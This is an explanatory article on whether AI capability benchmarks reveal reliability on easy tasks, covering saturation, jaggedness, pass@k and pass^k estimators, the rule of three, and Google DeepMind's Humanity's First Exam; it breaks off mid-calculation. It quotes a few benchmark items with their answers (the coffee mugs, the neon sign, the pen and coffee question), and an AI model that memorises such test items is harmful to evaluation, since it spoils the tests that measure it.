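# Do capability benchmarks show how reliable AI models are on tasks that people find easy?

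## What capability benchmarks measure and which tasks count as easy

A capability benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with known answers, scored to show what an AI model can do. Most of the models are large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text (and now often images) to answer questions, write software and follow instructions. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and the scores then inform deployment decisions and policy, as Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) note in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. Reliability, by contrast, is how consistently a system gives correct results across repeated attempts and equivalent versions of a task. Someone who wants a model to count stock or read invoices needs to know how reliable it is at least as much as they need to know the hardest problem it has solved.

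*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) is a typical recent benchmark. It was created because models had passed 90% on MMLU, a popular older test of school and university subjects, and researchers could no longer learn much about the best systems from such scores. It has 2,500 questions across dozens of subjects, all multiple-choice or short-answer so that a program can mark them. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed, according to the University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026), and the organisers tried every question on leading models first, rejecting any that a model got right. The low scores at launch in early 2025 (2.7% for OpenAI's GPT-4o) are therefore partly due to this filter, as well as to the difficulty of the subject matter.

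The usual score is accuracy, the share of questions the model gets right, most often with one try at each (pass@1). Some benchmarks instead report the chance that at least one of several tries succeeds (pass@k). The stricter pass^k, which requires every try to succeed, is much less common. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a model that scores 95% always fails the same 5% of questions or occasionally fails each of them.

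### Saturation, and why tests retire with errors left in them

Benchmarks become less useful as models improve. When experts wrote GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, in late 2023, people with doctorates in the field scored 65% and the best model scored 39%; models passed the experts within roughly a year, as Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) recount in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*. By May 2026, Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) described the test as clearly saturated.

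A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. Akhtar and colleagues require that the differences among the top models be within statistical noise and that their scores be close to the highest observed. If only the first condition holds, they call the benchmark stagnant, because the top models may all be stuck at a low score. To measure how close the top scores are, they divide the gap between the first and fifth models by the noise expected in that gap, and call the result $R$. The saturation index is $\exp(-R^2)$, which approaches 1 as the gap shrinks to zero. Of 60 text benchmarks, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more, which the study counts as high.

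That count depends on how the study estimates noise. The study treats a benchmark of $n$ questions as if it had only $\sqrt{n}$, so that a few very large tests don't dominate. On a test of 10,000 questions where the first model scores 95% and the fifth 93%, the index is 0.70, just inside the high band. If the formula used all 10,000 questions, the same gap would be about six times its expected noise and the index would be almost zero. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full question counts across their sample, the ranking of benchmarks hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same one of five bands. The index also doesn't account for how close scores are to the maximum, so some of the 29 may be stagnant rather than nearly solved. "About half" is therefore a rough figure, though few people in the field would dispute that saturation is common.

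Models may still make mistakes on a saturated test, which is one that can no longer be used to rank them. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) describes a cycle in which researchers publish a test on which models score below 50%, and scores climb until they level off at around 90 to 95%. Researchers then attribute the remaining errors to wrong or ambiguous answer keys and move on to a harder test. GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, followed this pattern. Scores levelled off at about 95%, and some developers left it out of their release reports.

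Faulty answer keys explain some of the apparent failures on benchmarks, but not all. Vendrow and colleagues checked samples from fifteen benchmarks by hand and found that bad questions accounted for more than half of the apparent failures on most of them. Real failures remained. In one question, somebody stirs coffee with a pen, which is a bad idea because "it got full of ink", and the model must say whether "it" is the pen or the coffee. Most of the models they tried in January 2025 got this wrong. Once a test is retired at 95%, developers have little reason to work on the last few points, and users have no published figure for them.

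### Hard problems solved, easy questions missed

The best-known failures on elementary tasks are now in the past. *Jagged Intelligence*, an unsigned page of notes, records that chatbots asked to count the r's in "strawberry" kept answering two for a long time; the right answer is three. Models take in text as chunks of several letters, which partly explains the error. Language Log's *AIs on Rs in "strawberry"* drew a long thread of comments on the subject in August 2024. In July 2024, a leading model judged 9.11 to be larger than 9.9.

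*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) is a benchmark of elementary questions from Google researchers. In one question, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and must say how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The answer is four, and several models from different companies get it wrong. The paper opens with recent progress by such models: gold-medal performance at the world finals of the ICPC, a programming contest for university teams; formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid dynamics; and a reported formalization of the generalized Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics.

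### Which tasks count as easy

Nobody finds the question about mugs hard, but researchers who want to measure failures on easy questions need a rule for choosing those questions, and they use several.

A task can count as easy because it needs no special knowledge. Kelly and colleagues required that people could solve each question with common sense or perception alone. Reviewers had to agree that the question met this requirement, that it was simple to explain, and that failing it would be absurd. This is a judgement about what people can do, and it can be made without testing anyone.

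Other researchers measure how well people do on the tasks. The ARC-AGI puzzles ask the solver to infer a hidden rule from a few coloured grids and apply it to a new one. For the second edition, the organisers tested 400 people on computers, their president, Greg Kamradt, told Scientific American in *AI's Achilles Heel*. The average person scored 66%, and the pooled answers of any five to ten people contained a correct solution to every puzzle. These results support the claim that people can do the tasks, but they are weaker evidence that the tasks are easy, since the average participant missed about a third.

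In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) asked people how hard various questions were and looked for a countable feature that matched the answers. For addition, this was the number of digits to carry. They then converted the feature to a scale from 0 to 100, the percentage of average people expected to fail. Unscrambling "efe" into a word scores 18, and adding 24,427 and 7,120 scores 35.

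The time people take to solve a task also helps show how easy it is. Kamradt put the first ARC puzzles at about five seconds each and the second set at a minute or two each; Margondai and colleagues cite a median of 2.2 minutes for the second set. But people answer some questions quickly and wrongly, so a short solving time does not always mean a task is easy. Epoch AI reports that GPT-5.5 Pro, a strong model of spring 2026, still regularly missed one GSM8K problem. The problem is an accidental trick question that people miss too, so the model's errors on it are weak evidence that it fails at grade-school arithmetic.

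How easy people find a task also depends on the conditions under which they do it. *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements* revisited an earlier experiment in which people had outperformed language models at understanding short statements. People did reasonably well only when they could look back and forth between the statements and the question. When the experimenters made rereading harder, human accuracy fell below that of a range of models. A human baseline, the score that people get on the same test, therefore means little without a description of the test conditions. It is safest to call a task easy when people need no expertise to do it, nearly all of them succeed, and it takes them a few seconds.

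### Where "jagged" comes from

This unevenness, in which a model does hard tasks but fails some that people find easy, is usually called jaggedness. The term entered the field through *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023), which reports an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some of whom worked with GPT-4. On 18 tasks that suited the model, consultants with access finished 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced markedly better results. On another task, chosen because it was beyond the model, those with access were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer. The researchers called the boundary between the two kinds of task the "jagged technological frontier", and tasks on either side of it can look equally difficult to the person doing them. The experiment included no elementary tasks,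 and because the researchers picked the failing task on purpose, it can show what happens when people cross the boundary but not how often they will meet it.

The shift to elementary tasks came on 25 July 2024, when the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy posted *Jagged Intelligence*. He used the phrase to describe how the best models solve complex mathematical problems yet struggle with "some very dumb problems". His examples were comparing 9.11 with 9.9, counting the r's in "barrier", playing noughts and crosses, and judging whether two circles overlap. Ethan Mollick, a co-author of the consultants study, replied with a link to that study, and Karpathy acknowledged that the phrase might have come from there. O'Toole (2026) reconstructs the exchange in *Phrase*, a note to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, and thinks Karpathy probably did borrow the phrase.

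The observation that AI abilities are uneven predates the term "jagged". Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, trace it to the roboticist Hans Moravec, who remarked in 1988 that computers needed relatively little computation for high-level reasoning and a great deal for perception. They also point out that people have uneven skills, so "jagged" has to mean uneven in comparison with some human group, either average adults or experts. They express each score as a number of standard deviations above or below the human mean and use the spread of those numbers as an index of jaggedness. In their two-task illustration, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was 1.99 standard deviations above the mean in competition mathematics and 1.02 below it on ARC puzzles, for an index of 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, had an index of 0.91, mostly because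 it had improved on the puzzles. Two tasks are far too few to show that models in general are becoming less jagged. A low index also doesn't show that a model is reliable, because a model equally bad at everything would score zero.

### Order, level and location

People who say that benchmarks do or don't track reliability may mean any of three things. Suppose three models score 80%, 90% and 97% on a demanding exam and get 12%, 6% and 3% of a set of elementary questions wrong.

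Models that score higher on the exam also make fewer elementary mistakes, so the exam ranks the three models correctly by reliability. A buyer choosing among them needs only that ranking. Rank correlation across models measures how well the two orders agree, but this agreement is hard to establish for the leading models, which buyers care about most, because a saturated benchmark cannot rank them.

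*Level* concerns whether a score near the ceiling means almost no failures, and here it does not. A model that gets 3% of elementary questions wrong makes thirty mistakes in a thousand, which may be harmless in a brainstorming tool but disastrous in a pharmacy. Vendrow and colleagues distinguish a model's capability frontier, the most advanced tasks it can do, from its reliability frontier, the most advanced tasks it does consistently without error.

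A benchmark average can also mislead about how well a model performs for a user when the benchmark's mix of questions differs from the user's. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, the economist Gans (2026) compares a model's knowledge to a bridge whose spans are alternately 2 and 8 metres long, the longer ones being more dangerous. An inspector who averages the spans gets 5 metres. A walker spends 80% of the crossing on the long spans, so the average weighted by time on each span is 6.8 metres. Doubling the number of pylons halves every span but leaves the 80% unchanged. The two averages differ because the inspector counts each span once, whatever its length. A benchmark that sampled questions in the proportions in which users ask them would avoid this discrepancy.

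*Location* refers to where failures occur, and in particular whether success on hard tasks implies success on easy ones. For people it largely does, which is why nobody tests a candidate engineer on basic addition. Zhou and colleagues found that this inference does not hold for models up to GPT-4. The models' accuracy fell as questions got harder for people, so the failures were not random, but there was almost no range of difficulty in which the models made no errors. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty.

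Later work suggests that newer models show the same mismatch. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) found that, of the third of logical reasoning items that students find hardest, about one in three were each solved by more than 90% of models. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports that human difficulty predicts a model's failures less well as models get better at reasoning. Models with the same score can also fail on different questions. *KCSAT-ML* (2026) uses official error rates from South Korea's university entrance exam to measure how closely a model's failures follow human difficulty, separately from its total score. It finds that extra reasoning time changes which questions a model gets right as well as how many. The comparison is approximate because students took the exam in its original format, often multiple choice, while the models had to supply short answers.

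## How reliability is defined and calculated

Researchers have to give a model each task several times to tell whether it fails that task every time or only occasionally. Two scores can be calculated from the number of successes on each task and then averaged over all tasks. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the probability that all k succeed. When k is 1, both equal pass@1, the usual accuracy score.

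### One success or every success

Pass@k suits work that is easy to check. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, used it to score Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing software, on 164 short programming problems. A further-trained version solved 37.7% of the problems at the first attempt, and for 77.5% of them at least one of 100 attempts was correct. Programmers can benefit from the higher figure if they have automatic tests to reject the programs that don't work. Without such tests, most of the gain disappears. When Chen and colleagues kept only the attempt to which the model assigned the highest probability, they solved 44.5% of the problems.

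At large k, lucky guesses can also raise pass@k. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie et al., 2025) tested models on probability problems whose answers took only 30 different values. With 8,192 attempts per problem, a fairly small model got every problem right at least once. Someone guessing at random among 30 answers would have a probability of $1-(29/30)^{100}$, or about 97%, of being right at least once in just 100 tries.

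*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) proposed pass^k, the chance that a model succeeds at a task on all k attempts, for work in which nobody picks out the good attempts. The benchmark tests agents, models that carry out a task over many steps using tools such as a database, on handling refunds, exchanges and flight changes for simulated customers. If an agent wrongly refuses a refund, it doesn't help the customer that the agent would have granted one on another try. GPT-4o, the best model tested, completed about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8 was below 25%.

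Researchers estimate both measures by counting. Suppose a model attempts a task n times and succeeds c times. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ ways to choose k of those attempts, and $\binom{c}{k}$ of the choices contain only successes, while $\binom{n-c}{k}$ contain only failures. For one task, therefore,

$$\text{pass}^{\wedge}k \approx \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass@}k \approx 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}},$$

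and the benchmark score is the mean over all tasks. With 8 successes in 10 attempts, the estimate of pass^5 is 56/252, or 22%. The estimate of pass@5 is 100%, because there were only two failures and any five attempts must include a success.

With few runs per task, estimating pass^k by raising the observed success rate, c/n, to the power k makes a model look more reliable than it is, on average. Suppose a model succeeds half the time, so that its true pass^2 is 25%, and we run it twice. It will succeed zero, one or two times with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The shortcut gives estimates of 0%, 25% and 100%, which average 37.5%. The counting formula gives 0%, 0% and 100%, which average the correct 25%. Chen and colleagues show that the equivalent shortcut for pass@k is also biased. In this example, the shortcut for pass@2 is too low, averaging 62.5% when the true value is 75%.

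### Two models with the same average

Pass^k depends on both how often a model succeeds and how its successes are spread over the tasks. For example, two models can each have a pass@1 of 80%. A "scattered" model succeeds 80% of the time on every task, while a "fixed" model always succeeds on 80% of the tasks and never on the rest. For the scattered model, pass@5 is $1-0.2^5$, or 99.97%, and pass^5 is $0.8^5$, or 32.8%. For the fixed model, both are 80%, because its result on a given task never changes.

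| Attempts (k) | Scattered model, pass@k | Scattered model, pass^k | Fixed model, pass@k and pass^k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 96% | 64% | 80% |
| 5 | 99.97% | 32.8% | 80% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 10.7% | 80% |

A model with average success μ has a pass^k between $\mu^k$, when it is equally likely to succeed on every task, and μ, when it always or never succeeds on each. GPT-4o averaged 61% in the retail test, so its pass^8 could have been anywhere from about 2% to 61%. It was a little under 25%, which means the model could do some tasks nearly every time, while its success on many others was partly luck.

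Which of the two invented models is better depends on who uses it. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) prefer failures that fall on a fixed, identifiable set of tasks, because developers can debug those tasks or avoid using the model for them. But scattered errors have an advantage when answers are short enough to compare. If a user asks the model with scattered errors the same question five times and takes the majority answer, it will be right at least 94% of the time, provided the errors are independent, compared with 80% for the model with fixed failures.

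Pass^k also describes a particular kind of use, in which the same task comes up repeatedly. The fixed model's 80% is an advantage to a shop that receives the same refund request every day, but not to somebody working through a varied list. A person who gives either model five different tasks, drawn at random from the benchmark, will see all five succeed with probability $0.8^5$, or 33%. For such a person only the average matters, and it has to be very high. A model that succeeds on 99% of tasks will complete a list of 100 without an error 37% of the time.

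### From repeated runs to rewordings

Repeated runs test only the variation caused by randomness in how a model produces its answer, and developers can turn most of that randomness off. A model that always gave the same answer to the same text would have a pass^k equal to its pass@1 at any k, but it might still fail when a user phrased the question differently. A model is called brittle if its success disappears when a task changes in ways that should not matter. Measuring brittleness requires varying the question.

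Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, carry the formulas over. For each question they define A as the probability that the model succeeds on a randomly chosen wording with the same meaning. They call it the question's accessibility and estimate it by the share of tested wordings that the model gets right. Averaging over questions (written E) gives

$$\text{at least one success in } k \text{ wordings: } E[1-(1-A)^k], \qquad \text{success in all } k\text{: } E[A^k].$$

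These are pass@k and pass^k with rewordings in place of repeated runs, and the same counting estimators apply. In a side experiment, Faghih and colleagues found that answers usually disagreed more between two wordings of a question than between two runs of one wording, so pass^k from a single wording tends to overstate how dependable a model is for people who phrase the question their own way. *Humanity's First Exam*, the set of elementary questions from Google researchers, applies a form of pass^4 to prompt families, each made up of a question and close variants that test the same skill.

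When k = 2, the at-least-once score, $1-(1-A)^2 = 2A - A^2$, and the all-success score, $A^2$, always sum to $2A$, or twice the mean. If two models have the same mean, the one that is more likely to succeed on both wordings must therefore be less likely to succeed on at least one.

For larger k the sum is no longer constant, and the result depends on the shape of what Faghih and colleagues call the reliability curve, R(τ). It shows the share of questions on which the model's success probability is at least τ. Dragoi and colleagues had already used the same kind of curve for repeated runs. For the scattered model above, the curve stays at 100% up to τ = 0.8 and then drops to zero. For the fixed model, it is 80% for every τ above zero. The area under each curve is 0.8, because that area always equals the model's mean success probability.

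Suppose two models have equal means and their curves cross once. Then the model whose curve is lower on the left and higher on the right does at least as well on all-success at every k, and no better on at-least-once success. Faghih and colleagues prove this with a standard result about convex functions, but there is a shorter route. Both scores are weighted areas under the reliability curve:

$$E[A^k]=\int_0^1 k\tau^{k-1}R(\tau)\,d\tau, \qquad E[1-(1-A)^k]=\int_0^1 k(1-\tau)^{k-1}R(\tau)\,d\tau.$$

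Because the means are equal, the area the first model loses to the left of the crossing equals the area it gains to the right. The all-success weight, $k\tau^{k-1}$, increases with $\tau$, so the gain outweighs the loss and the first model ranks higher. It ranks lower on the at-least-once measure, because that weight, $k(1-\tau)^{k-1}$, decreases with $\tau$ and the loss outweighs the gain.

Such reversals also occur in practice. Faghih and colleagues found them, at k = 5, in about half of the pairs of models whose means were nearly equal. A large enough lead in average success prevents a reversal. The scattered model would match the fixed model's pass^5 of 80% if its success rate on every task rose to 95.6%, and above that rate it would lead on both measures. The choice of formula therefore matters most when a buyer is comparing models with similar average scores.

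### How many clean trials high reliability takes

The formulas so far treat success probabilities as known, but probabilities near 100% are hard to measure because failures are rare and a short test may not contain any. If a model fails each independent trial with probability p, it completes n trials without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately $-\ln(0.05)/n$, or about 3/n. So n trials without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% with the same confidence takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

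Statisticians call this the rule of three, and drug regulators use it for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, an article on drug safety, dates its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies it to tests in which evaluators try to provoke harmful output. A model that produces such output once in 1,000 prompts would have a 73% chance of passing a 313-prompt test without a failure. Zero failures on 520 prompts shows only that the rate is below 0.57%, and zero failures on 2,100, the largest of the eight test sets examined, shows only that it is below 0.14%. The same arithmetic applies to capability benchmarks. A perfect score on the 2,500 questions of *Humanity's Last Exam* would still be consistent with a failure rate of 0.12% on questions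 of that kind.

A model's true failure rate also has to be well below the target for the model to have a good chance of passing the test. A model with a true failure rate of 0.05%, half the permitted 0.1%, would have only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. If it failed once, its true rate could still be below 0.1%, but the tester would need about 4,700 trials in total, with no other failures, to show that.

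Independence is a demanding condition. Running thirty questions 100 times each gives 3,000 attempts, but still only thirty questions. If the model gets all of them right every time, the result is strong evidence about those thirty, but the model could still always fail on as many as one in ten questions of the same type. Running many questions only a few times each leaves the failure rate on each question uncertain. Five successes out of five on one question are compatible, at the same 95% confidence, with a failure rate of 45% on that question. Faghih and colleagues call a question "reliable" if the model answered it correctly in every wording they tried. They accordingly treat the label as a description of the test rather than a guarantee.

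For simple tasks, a program can generate as many new questions as a test needs. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses templates for grade-school word problems, evaluations of a million questions, and a sampling method that becomes more efficient when failures are concentrated. On one template, OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b, set to low reasoning effort, had an estimated failure rate of 0.025%, compared with 0.061% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a small model specialised in mathematics. An ordinary benchmark would show both at or near 100%, even though the Qwen model's estimated failure rate is more than twice as high. These estimates apply only to questions from that template, and testing each further skill this way would require a similar generator, with answers that a program can mark.

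Sampling alone cannot certify reliability to the standards of some other industries. Aviation aims for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that certifying a failure probability of one in a billion per run would take about three billion runs without a failure. As an alternative, the paper considers proving mathematically that a program works on most inputs and sampling only the rest. That requires a program whose behaviour people can reason about line by line, which rules out large language models.

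### A separate property or a stricter bar

Researchers disagree about whether reliability metrics measure something distinct from accuracy. One view is that reliability is accuracy held to a stricter standard. Pass^k is calculated only from success probabilities, so a model that improves on every task also improves its pass^k. A model that was always right would also be perfectly consistent. On this view, the formulas need no changes, and testers only need to choose a larger k.

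Rabanser and colleagues accept the argument for a perfect model but reply that current agents are far from perfect, and that two agents with equal accuracy can fail in very different ways. At an average of 80%, pass^5 can lie between 33% and 80%, and at 99% it must lie between 95% and 99%. The chance of at least one failure in five runs can therefore vary by a factor of 3.4 at 80%, and by a factor of nearly five at 99%, from 1% to 4.9%. How failures are spread over tasks still matters to anyone who counts failures, however close the average gets to 100%.

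If reliability is separate from accuracy, a measure of it should not include accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues propose twelve metrics for agents. One of them, the consistency of outcomes, is the average of $(2p-1)^2$ over tasks, where p is the success rate on each task. It is 1 when every task always succeeds or always fails, and 0 when every task succeeds half the time. The fixed model gets 1 and the scattered model 0.36. *SEATauBench* (2026), a test of agents in Southeast Asian languages, instead divides pass^3 by pass@1, which gives 1 for the fixed model and 0.64 for the scattered one.

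A model can get a perfect score on either measure while failing a large share of its tasks, and under the consistency formula even a model that fails every task every time is perfectly consistent. Both measures also depend partly on accuracy. If the scattered model's success rate rises from 80% to 90% on every task, its consistency rises from 0.36 to 0.64 and its ratio from 0.64 to 0.81, although its failures are as scattered as before.

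Some algebra shows how close the two views are. Writing C for the consistency score and μ for average accuracy, and ignoring the error that comes from estimating with few runs,

$$\text{pass}^{\wedge}2 = \mu - \frac{1-C}{4}.$$

For the scattered model this is 0.80 − 0.16 = 0.64, as in the table. Pass^2 is therefore accuracy minus a penalty for inconsistency. Someone deciding whether to rely on a model needs this combined figure, since a consistently wrong model is useless to them. Accuracy and the penalty are needed separately to improve the model, because teaching it new tasks and removing chance failures from familiar ones may call for different work.

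The stricter-bar view also leaves open where to set the bar, and that choice can change which model ranks as more reliable. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) had agents collect trade records from a deliberately faulty data service and scored each run from 0 to 1. GPT-5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 had almost the same mean score, 0.930 and 0.924. GPT-5 scored at least 0.9 in 72% of its runs, compared with 60% for Haiku. But the average over the worst fifth of runs was 0.720 for GPT-5 and 0.799 for Haiku, and GPT-5 scored zero in its worst run while Haiku never scored below 0.787. GPT-5 is therefore more reliable for a user who needs nearly complete records, and Haiku for one who mainly needs to avoid very low scores. With 50 runs per model, both differences are rough estimates.

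Engineers have an older definition, in which reliability is the probability that a system performs its intended function without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. This is close to the stricter-bar view, because a machine that never starts is unreliable under both. Rabanser and colleagues think engineers cannot yet apply this definition directly to AI agents, since nobody has settled what counts as a failure or what requests an agent will receive. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, think engineers can adapt it if every reliability claim comes with a definition of failure, a description of the intended conditions of use, and evidence gathered under those conditions.

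The definition of failure can matter as much as the formula. Most benchmarks count it as a failure when a model declines to answer or asks for human help. Pan and colleagues would count this as a success if the model had recognised that its reasoning was incomplete or unsupported, and would count a correct answer reached by invalid reasoning as a failure. Their rule suits uses in which a wrong answer does more harm than a delay. Testers who use it also need to report how often the model declines, because a model could score 100% on pass^k at any k by declining every question as beyond its ability.

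## Humanity's First Exam and repeated answers to elementary questions

*Humanity's First Exam* combines results from repeated runs and changed questions in one score. Google DeepMind released the benchmark on 24 November 2026 with results for 18 models, including frontier models and cheaper ones built for speed. Other benchmarks had tested whether a model succeeds on every run, or whether it can handle variants of a question, but Kelly and colleagues knew of none that tested both on elementary questions with text and images.

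Each exam question calls for a single reply. Kelly and colleagues left out longer tasks with tools so that the scores would depend on the model alone. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that the models had no web search, no way to run code and no system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer usually gives a chatbot). A chatbot that can enlarge part of a picture or write a short program to count letters may therefore get different results.

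### How Google DeepMind chose the questions

When a new frontier model comes out, people post its silliest mistakes on X and Reddit. Kelly and colleagues began by collecting widely shared examples, which fell into five areas: logical reasoning, visual perception, basic arithmetic and counting, following constraints, and questions with a false premise. They excluded requests to draw pictures because they wanted answers that could be marked objectively. They then built a trial set of 500 questions from social media, public lists of failures and elementary reasoning exams. Many questions needed several skills, so the researchers labelled the skills in each one and grouped the labels into 23 narrower abilities.

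For each ability, Humanity's First Exam has new questions, called seeds, that had not appeared online. Each seed had to test only one ability, and reviewers had to approve it on simplicity, relatability and "shock value", the three yes-or-no judgements that the exam uses to define an easy task. In May and June 2026, five models answered each candidate question four times: Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A question qualified only if at least one of the twenty answers was wrong, so models score lower on the exam than they would on elementary questions in general.

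The process produced 321 seeds. The finished exam has 136 families, each with a seed and three variants, making 544 prompts (a prompt is the text, and any picture, that the model receives). Faisal reports that the variants change the wording, objects or layout but keep the underlying logic. The families cover only 20 of the 23 abilities, and none tests structural analogies, which have the form "A is to B as C is to D".

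According to *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026), 316 of the exam's prompts, in 79 families, include pictures, and the other 228, in 57 families, are text only. Thirteen of the text-only families have strict instructions about format or what to leave out, so a model must suppress its usual way of answering. Another eight have rules for manipulating symbols regardless of their meaning. General arithmetic has only three families and cause and effect only two, so a single failed family would halve a model's score on cause and effect. The exam can show roughly how often a model fails on elementary questions overall, but it is far too small to certify any one ability.

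Google DeepMind published 112 of the prompts and kept 432 private so that developers cannot train models on their answers, but this means outsiders can check the wording and answer key of only about a fifth of the exam. A public contest on Kaggle, Google's website for machine-learning competitions, runs until 15 December 2026 and offers $50,000 in prizes for everyday questions that current models still get wrong. Rojas expects the winning entries to influence later versions of the exam. If they do, scores from different versions will not be directly comparable.

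### Two of the public questions

To answer the question about coffee mugs, a model has to decide which mugs are in front, look for steam above each of them and count the ones without any. Kelly and colleagues classify the question as object counting, but a model can count correctly and still fail it. It might include a mug from further back and answer five instead of four, or see steam where there is none and answer three.

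The other example, filed under colour identification, shows a neon sign with five words. The model must give the colour of the third letter of each word, in order and separated by semicolons. The correct answer is "green; yellow; white; blue; blue". The model has to read the words and find each third letter before it can name the colours, so this question also draws on more than one ability.

Small error rates also accumulate within an elementary question, such as the one about the neon sign. If a model names the colour of each letter correctly 99% of the time, independently of the others, it will get all five right 95% of the time. A person asked to read sixteen such signs would find the task tedious before finding it difficult, but the model would have to name 80 colours in a row without a mistake, which it would do only 45% of the time.

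### What a model must do to pass a family

The exam's main score, family pass^4, is the probability that a model answers all four prompts in a family correctly on four attempts each, averaged over the 136 families. A pass therefore takes 16 correct answers. If $p_1$ to $p_4$ are the probabilities that the model answers each of the four prompts correctly on one attempt, the score for the family is

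$$p_1^4 \times p_2^4 \times p_3^4 \times p_4^4.$$

Faisal states the 16-answer rule explicitly. Techkoll's *Ingen av 18 AI-modeller svarade rätt varje gång i nytt Deepmind-test* (2026), a Swedish summary of the press coverage, also reports that even GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, could not give 16 correct answers in a row.

The published scores also imply that the rule requires more than one attempt at each prompt. If a pass took only four correct answers, one for each prompt, a model's chance of failing a family could not exceed the sum of its error rates on the four prompts. The five best models all answered about 96% of prompts correctly or better. Even allowing for rounding, their error rates were at most 4.5%, so under that rule they could have failed at most 18% of families. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, one of the five, failed 19.5%.

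In practice, each model answered every prompt six times, Faisal reports, which gives 24 answers per family. The exam presumably uses the counting formula for pass^k to get from six attempts to four. If the model answered prompt $i$ correctly $c_i$ times out of six, its estimated score for the family is

$$\prod_{i=1}^{4} \frac{\binom{c_i}{4}}{\binom{6}{4}}.$$

The results fit this reading, because Astra's score of 92.4% corresponds to 125.7 of the 136 families, and a count of families passed would be a whole number.

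This scoring is severe. A family with 24 correct answers scores 1, but one wrong answer reduces the score to a third, because only five of the 15 ways to choose four attempts from six avoid the error. Two wrong answers on different prompts reduce the score to a ninth, and three on the same prompt reduce it to zero.

### Results for 18 models

The five best models answered between 96% and 98% of prompts correctly on a single attempt, but averaged 85.8% on family pass^4. GPT-6.2 Astra came first on that measure with 92.4%, followed by OpenAI's cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Gemini 4 Carbon, which Faisal describes as Google's flagship, scored lowest of the five, at 80.5%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, and the weakest of the 18 models scored 18.6%. On 28 November, Kaggle's public leaderboard still had the same order as the launch report.

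The lowest score, 18.6%, means that somebody who used the model sixteen times on variants of one task would usually see at least one mistake. The model could still answer most elementary questions correctly. If it answered 90% of prompts correctly, with its errors spread evenly, it would pass a family with probability $0.9^{16}$, or 18.5%.

Google DeepMind wrote the exam, but OpenAI's models score highest on it, so there is no sign that Google DeepMind favoured its own models. The question filtering may have slightly helped OpenAI, because the panel of models used for it included only one from OpenAI but two each from Google and Anthropic.

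The differences between neighbouring models are uncertain because 136 families is a small sample. Rojas reports that the researchers estimated the uncertainty by recalculating the score 10,000 times, each time using 136 families drawn at random from the exam, with repeats allowed. They drew whole families because a model that fails one prompt is more likely to fail its variants. A rough calculation gives a margin of four or five percentage points either side of Astra's score and nearly seven either side of Carbon's. Astra's lead over Carbon is probably real, but the seven points between Carbon and Fable could be due to the choice of questions. All the models answered the same questions, so comparing them family by family might separate them better.

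Kelly and colleagues also report family pass@4, a more lenient score that gives credit for succeeding at least once. All five leading models scored 100% on it. The researchers define the Family Reliability Gap as the lenient score minus the strict one, and it ranged from 7.6 percentage points for Astra to 80.1. They use the gap to distinguish a lack of ability from a failure to apply an ability consistently.

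However, the lenient score is weak evidence of ability. Faisal describes it as solving a family at least once. If one correct answer anywhere in the family is enough, a model can miss one of the four prompts every time and still get full credit. Lucky guesses can also raise the score, as with any pass@k score. For the leading models, the gap between the lenient and strict scores is just 100% minus the strict score, so it adds no information.

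### Errors concentrated in about a dozen families

Comparing a model's accuracy with its family pass^4 shows whether its errors are scattered or concentrated in a few families. Astra answered 97.8% of prompts correctly on a single attempt. If each answer had the same 2.2% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, Astra would give 16 correct answers in a row with probability

$$0.978^{16} \approx 0.70.$$

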